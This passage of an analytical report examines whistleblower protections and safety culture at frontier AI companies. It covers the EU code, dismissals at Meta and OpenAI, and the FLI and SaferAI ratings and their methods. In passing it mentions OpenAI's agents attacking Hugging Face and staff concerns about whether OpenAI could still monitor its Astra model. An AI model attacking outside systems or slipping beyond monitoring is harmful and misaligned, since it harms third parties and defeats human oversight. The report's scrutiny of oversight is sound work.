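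Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under Measure 8.3, signatories commit to promoting a "healthy risk culture". The measure lists possible signs of one: leaders set the tone, staff can challenge decisions, staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and the company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about severe risks. These are examples, so a company can comply without running or publishing a survey. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

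| Request in the 2024 letter | Company policy | Law |
|---|---|---|
| No contracts against risk-related criticism, no threat to vested pay | Largely met at OpenAI, which withdrew its clauses; Anthropic exempts safety concerns from any such clause | Partly met: SB 53 bars contracts that block protected reports, but not those that block public criticism |
| Verifiably anonymous channel to the board, regulators and independent experts | Partly met: both companies accept anonymous reports, but through their own channels | Partly met: SB 53 requires an anonymous internal channel at large developers |
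| Culture of open criticism | Disputed: both companies prohibit retaliation, but former OpenAI staff say that colleagues are afraid | Encouraged by Measure 8.3, under a voluntary code |
| Protection for publishing confidential information as a last resort | Not met | Met in part by the EU directive, for breaches of EU law; not met by SB 53 |

Staff do criticise the industry in public. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September, warned that AI could become too powerful for humans to control, and agreed to testify at a New York City Council hearing, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). But staff risk less by warning about AI in general than by making a specific complaint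 about their employer, and they are safer signing with a thousand others than alone.

### Wynn-Williams and Beiermeister

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook (now Meta), published *Careless People*, a memoir critical of the company, in March 2025. Meta invoked the non-disparagement clause in her 2017 severance agreement, and an arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book and making disparaging remarks about the company. Meta called the book false and out of date and said it had fired her for poor performance and toxic behaviour. She said the company had retaliated against her for reporting sexual harassment, and that the public needed to know what she had seen.

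Meta has a fair point that she accepted the severance terms and that promises matter. But the arbitrator enforced the contract without deciding whether her account was true, so an order like this bars even accurate criticism. Her book was mostly about politics and the company's dealings with China, and the letter's protection for "risk-related" criticism might have covered only parts of it. Still, the case is good evidence that a frontier AI company can enforce these clauses, so OpenAI gave up a power it might have been able to use.

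At OpenAI, Ryan Beiermeister led the team that wrote rules for how people may use its products. She opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raised concerns about child safety. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company dismissed her in January 2026, within weeks of her objections. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The company also said her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised.

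The timing is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show why OpenAI dismissed her. An employee who objects to a launch may also have broken a workplace rule, or a company may use a rule violation as a pretext to remove a critic. An investigator would want to know who made the complaint and when, whether the people who decided on the dismissal knew of her objections, and how OpenAI had treated similar complaints against others. Where SB 53 applies, an employee only has to show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, and the company must then prove that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The law probably doesn't cover objections to sexual content in a chatbot.

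### The safety researchers OpenAI dismissed

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around the start of October 2026, for reasons that are disputed. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, one of the two groups OpenAI had invited to examine the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

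Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that OpenAI first said it fired the three for breaking its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information, and cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI later said that each of them had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The company did not say publicly what they had shared or with whom.

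The three published a joint letter on 8 October and gave separate accounts of what they had been told. Korbak said a manager cited his communication with METR, gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Balesni said the company complained of too much contact with outside safety groups and implied a leak of intellectual property, which Balesni denies. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said she had been given access for recruiting work and later asked the IT department to remove it, but it never did.

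Wang's case differs from the other two because her alleged offence had no obvious link to outside researchers. This is consistent with both OpenAI's statement that the misconduct went beyond such contacts and her claim that the reasons were pretexts. All three denied telling The Information, a technology news site, about concerns over whether OpenAI could still monitor its Astra model. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

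American law probably gives them little help. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, wrote on X that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or to someone inside the company, but not those who go to private outsiders or the press. He added that it probably should not protect such disclosures, though he withheld judgement on the dismissals. His view is reasonable, because a company could hardly keep any secret if staff could lawfully share it with any outside group they chose. METR's case differs because OpenAI had chosen it. An auditor can do little to check executives if it hears only what they approve, and employees will tell it less if they fear for their jobs.

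The 2024 letter asked companies to let staff take concerns to an "appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise", and METR fits that description well. If Korbak's account is complete, OpenAI punished him for conduct that the letter asked companies to protect and that was part of his job. If he or the others repeatedly passed on technical secrets that no evaluator needed, the letter's exception for trade secrets would allow the company to act. OpenAI may have good legal reasons not to publish details of a personnel case, but those reasons do not explain why it would withhold specifics from the three people themselves, as they say it did.

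A research leader at OpenAI wrote in a memo to staff that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns and that it "strongly" agreed with the three on keeping outside evaluators and preserving the ability to monitor advanced models. The former employees wrote that colleagues were now afraid to speak up. Both statements could be true, because staff who do not know what the three did wrong cannot tell which conversations with METR are safe. An anonymous staff survey like the one described in Measure 8.3, with results from before and after the dismissals, would be far better evidence of whether staff are afraid than either side's word.

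## How outside ratings turn culture into scores

Two nonprofits, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and SaferAI, publish ratings that try to compare safety culture across companies. Neither has the access that nuclear assessors rely on, so both work from what companies publish or choose to tell them. FLI also uses press reports.

### From evidence to grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. FLI's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, test results and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered it.

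Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. FLI set no fixed weights within a domain, so one reviewer could base a governance grade mostly on corporate structure and another on the treatment of whistleblowers. FLI converted the letters to numbers on the US GPA scale, where an A is 4 and an F is 0. It averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

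Governance makes up a sixth of the overall grade. One of its four indicators covers reporting culture, so if a reviewer weighted the four equally, reporting culture would account for about 4 percent of a company's overall grade.

| Company | Overall grade | Governance grade | Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C- | 5.6 |
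| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | 4.7 |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | 0.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | 0.5 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | 0.0 |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | 0.5 |

Letter grades make some small differences look large. A C+ begins at 2.3, so OpenAI missed one by 0.02, although FLI's text gives OpenAI a C+ in one place. FLI also keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means the reviewers agreed or some gave a B and others a D.

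The Future of Life Institute graded six companies in the first edition of its *AI Safety Index* in 2024 and seven in July 2025. OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind in the July edition, Hardin (2025) reported in *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*. In December 2025, the grades ranged from C+ for Anthropic to D- for Alibaba Cloud, The American Bazaar reported. Reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* (2025) stressed a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their practices.

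### The reporting culture indicator

FLI comes closest to measuring culture directly in its "Reporting Culture & Whistleblowing Track Record" indicator, which uses six kinds of evidence: documented whistleblowing cases, the use of non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements, signals from leaders that encourage or discourage dissent, outside evidence that staff feel safe to speak, leaks of safety information, and departures linked to safety. Evidence from the past two years should count twice as much as older evidence, so that companies get credit for reforming.

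FLI also describes good practice as having at least one anonymous survey in which 70 percent or more of staff agree with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear", and no credible case of retaliation in the past two years. FLI does not set a minimum response rate, which is a weakness because the most frightened employees may be the least likely to reply.

The evidence sheet that FLI gave its reviewers cites no such survey for any of the nine companies. The reviewers had to use lawsuits, news stories and leaks to judge how safe staff feel, and much of that material has little to do with AI. One entry for Google concerns a sales employee in London who said the company had retaliated after she reported a manager's sexual remarks to clients. A judge dismissed her claims. The entry for Alibaba concerns a woman it fired in 2021 after she publicly accused her manager of sexual assault.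 Such cases are relevant because an engineer who sees a colleague punished for one kind of complaint may keep quiet about another, but they are weak evidence of how a company treats someone who warns that a model is dangerous. The entries for OpenAI and Meta, on Beiermeister's dismissal and the order against Wynn-Williams, are more relevant.

FLI found no reported whistleblower cases at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Some reviewers thought this gave them little to evaluate, and others noted the clean record. All three companies received an F for governance, partly because none has published a whistleblowing policy.

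FLI stopped collecting evidence a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and four months before the company dismissed three safety staff, so OpenAI's C for governance reflects neither event.

### How OpenAI's whistleblowing policy scored 5.4

FLI also scored each company's written whistleblowing policy and passed the results to the reviewers. It scored 29 items out of 10 each, most drawn from international standards, and sorted them into five groups. It averaged the items within each group, then averaged the five group scores. OpenAI's group scores were 8, 7, 6, 0 and 6, for an average of 5.4.

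OpenAI scored 8 for its reporting channels. It got full marks for offering several ways to report and a separate route for complaints about senior executives, but none for anonymous two-way communication, which would let investigators question people without knowing their names. It scored 7 for protecting whistleblowers. Its policy lists the kinds of retaliation it forbids, but does not commit the company to watch for retaliation in the year after a case closes.

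FLI gave OpenAI a 6 for investigations, with full marks for acknowledging reports within a week and giving feedback within three months, but none for a right of appeal. OpenAI's other 6 was for provisions specific to AI. Its policy protects people who report breaches of the company's safety framework, but FLI gave it no points for protecting reports to outside AI safety bodies. Contact with such groups was at issue in two of the October dismissals.

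The zero is for governance of the reporting system. This category covers independent certification and regular figures on how many reports were made, how they ended and whether the people who made them suffered retaliation. Members of Congress had asked OpenAI for some of these figures in 2024. No other company did much better. Meta scored 2, for training its staff, and the other seven scored zero. So FLI could compare what companies promise to whistleblowers, but had almost no figures on whether they keep those promises.

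The method of averaging also affects the result. Each group of items counts equally, so the four AI items together carry as much weight as the eight on reporting channels. OpenAI earned 169 of 290 possible points and Anthropic 170, but Anthropic's final score is 0.3 higher. Some marks are also debatable. For example, FLI gave Anthropic zero on the item about a separate channel for complaints about executives, although Anthropic's framework sends complaints about the executive who oversees the framework to a board member.

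Anthropic, OpenAI and Google score within 0.3 points of one another on written policy, but their governance grades range from B to C-. The difference in grades must come mostly from the reviewers' views of company structure and track record. The reviewers wrote that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies.

### SaferAI's three culture criteria

SaferAI takes a narrower approach, scoring only the text of companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0 percent on a criterion it does not mention and 100 percent for an exemplary commitment, and "we will" scores higher than "we may". Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to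 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

These totals are low partly because the researchers chose a standard they call aspirational. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score only 51 percent.

Three of the criteria concern culture. On one of them, tone from the top, Anthropic and xAI scored 50 percent, while Meta and Google DeepMind scored 10 percent. xAI earned its score with warnings about the risks of AI and statements such as "xAI seriously considers safety and security while developing and advancing AI models". Almost any company could write such statements, so this criterion gives very little information about what leaders do when safety conflicts with a deadline.

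The second criterion, risk culture, measures whether attention to risk is part of daily work. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and also develops models, scored highest with 75 percent because its framework describes regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of danger. Anthropic and xAI each scored 50 percent, Anthropic for compulsory security training and xAI for saying it might survey employees about future developments in AI. Nine companies, including OpenAI, scored 10 percent or less.

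SaferAI calls reporting culture "speak-up culture." Anthropic scored 90 percent on it because its framework provides for anonymous reports, forbids retaliation and limits non-disparagement agreements. xAI scored 75 percent and OpenAI 25 percent, while NVIDIA scored 10 percent or less despite leading on risk culture. OpenAI lost marks because its framework mentions a whistleblowing policy without promising not to retaliate. The policy itself makes that promise, and FLI gave the policy 10 out of 10 on that item, but Stelling and colleagues did not count the promise because it is in a separate document.

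SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to FLI. Anthropic's 34 percent rating applies to a framework dated May 2025, which the company has since replaced.

### Why xAI scored 75 percent and 1 out of 10

By SaferAI's speak-up score alone, xAI would seem to be among the best companies for whistleblowers, but FLI gave xAI's whistleblowing policy 1.0 out of 10 and the company's governance an F. Both raters had read the same passage, in which xAI says its employees can raise concerns with government agencies about imminent threats to public safety.

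Stelling and colleagues judged that this passage, together with a commitment to protect people who report breaches of the framework, met most of a single criterion. In FLI's rating, the passage was relevant mainly to one item out of 29, information about reporting outside the company, and earned 3 points out of 10. FLI also asked who investigates a report, how quickly the reporter gets an answer and whether a non-disparagement agreement could stop someone from speaking. It gives zero when it finds no information, and xAI has not published a whistleblowing policy.

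The dates explain part of the gap. SaferAI scored a framework from August 2025. FLI collected evidence until June 2026, but xAI did not answer that year's survey, so FLI used the company's answers for the December 2025 edition. A full reply to the 2026 survey might have raised xAI's score without any change in how the company treats its staff.

The F for governance also rests on evidence that SaferAI did not consider. In May 2024, xAI gave up its legal status as a benefit corporation, a company with a declared public purpose, but kept describing itself as one in court. FLI's sheet also records a leak of internal documents by employees worried about how xAI would use recordings of their faces. The two results are compatible, because a company can publish a good statement about whistleblowers and still have weak governance. Neither rating shows whether an engineer at xAI could safely object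 to a launch.

### The weakened pause pledges

The reviewers' most serious charge is that companies have backed away from promises to pause development if a model became too dangerous for its safeguards. Several safety frameworks had included such promises, but FLI reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped them, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost", and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios put the charge in its headline, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

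In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause alone when it issued version 3 of its framework. The new version separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and replaces some firm commitments with public goals. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with publishing extensive reasons for the change. Anthropic argues in the framework that if other developers would create nearly the same danger anyway, a company that stops by itself reduces the total risk very little. The previous version had already said that in such a case "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic now requires its board and an independent trust to approve any decision that relies heavily on this argument.

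The argument is plausible for a single company. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has similarly warned that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. But if every company reasons this way, each can point to the others, and one that lowers its standards lowers them for all. As a partial answer, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development in 2026, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. All three, however, would wait for competitors in several countries to stop at the same time.

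Under INSAG-4, safety should be an overriding priority, and a pledge that lapses when a competitor keeps going falls short of that. It is still better for a company to explain a change than to make it silently. When Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks in 2025, they gave no clear justification for the weaker wording, and Stelling and colleagues found that outsiders could not easily tell whether the companies had learned something or lowered their standards. xAI's case looks worse than Google's. Its draft framework set specific limits on dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the limits for cyberattacks. The final version, published in August, left the limits out.

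### Objections and the raters' defences

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they score commitments rather than conduct. A company's score may therefore be too low if it has strong habits but a short framework, or too high if it breaks detailed promises. Their criteria also don't assess whether a measure is any good. A company can earn marks for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch anything.

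The defence of rating companies on their frameworks is that outsiders can hold them to those documents, especially now that California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own. Scoring one type of document also stops large companies from gaining marks just by publishing more. And because SaferAI publishes its reasons for every score, a reader who thinks xAI's 75 percent is too generous can see why it received that score. But the prospect of a fine gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording, which would lower its score regardless of what its engineers do.

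FLI admits that its focus on documented practices "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". It also has to assume that official statements are true. Anthropic, for example, told FLI that it had fully implemented most of the measures in its framework, and FLI could not check this.

FLI's method rewards disclosure as well as safety. Google has no public whistleblowing policy, but it described its internal one in the survey and scored 5.6, slightly more than OpenAI, whose policy is public. Answering the survey is also one of the ten indicators for information sharing. FLI replies that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company that discloses little also does little. That is true, and a company that wants credit for good practices can describe them. But a low score may still be evidence of secrecy rather than a poor culture.

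The two ratings also overlap, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. For its safety frameworks domain, FLI uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on evidence that SaferAI supplied, although FLI's own reviewers assign the grades. Both put Anthropic first for its framework, partly on the basis of the same evidence. They sometimes disagree. SaferAI puts Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, while FLI's reviewers preferred Google's framework. SaferAI discloses a conflict of interest of its own. It helped G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, and G42 came third.

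FLI also takes sides in the debate over AI. Its chair, Max Tegmark, used the release of the 2026 index to say that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff", Axios reported. Some of its reviewers are campaigners too. Sneha Revanur runs a group that lobbies for AI regulation, and Stuart Russell endorsed the "Right to Warn" letter. In a comment on FLI's website, Russell wrote that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Reviewers with strong views can still grade fairly, and FLI publishes the evidence they used. FLI also does not seem to favour its supporters, since Elon Musk was an early one and his company got an F.

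One indicator is a clearer sign of advocacy. It counts whether a company has endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. A company could reject the ban and still run careful tests, so the indicator measures a political position more than a safety practice. It probably has little effect on the grades. Z.ai's chief executive was the only one from the nine companies to sign, and FLI's reviewers gave Z.ai a D for information sharing, the domain in which the signature counts.
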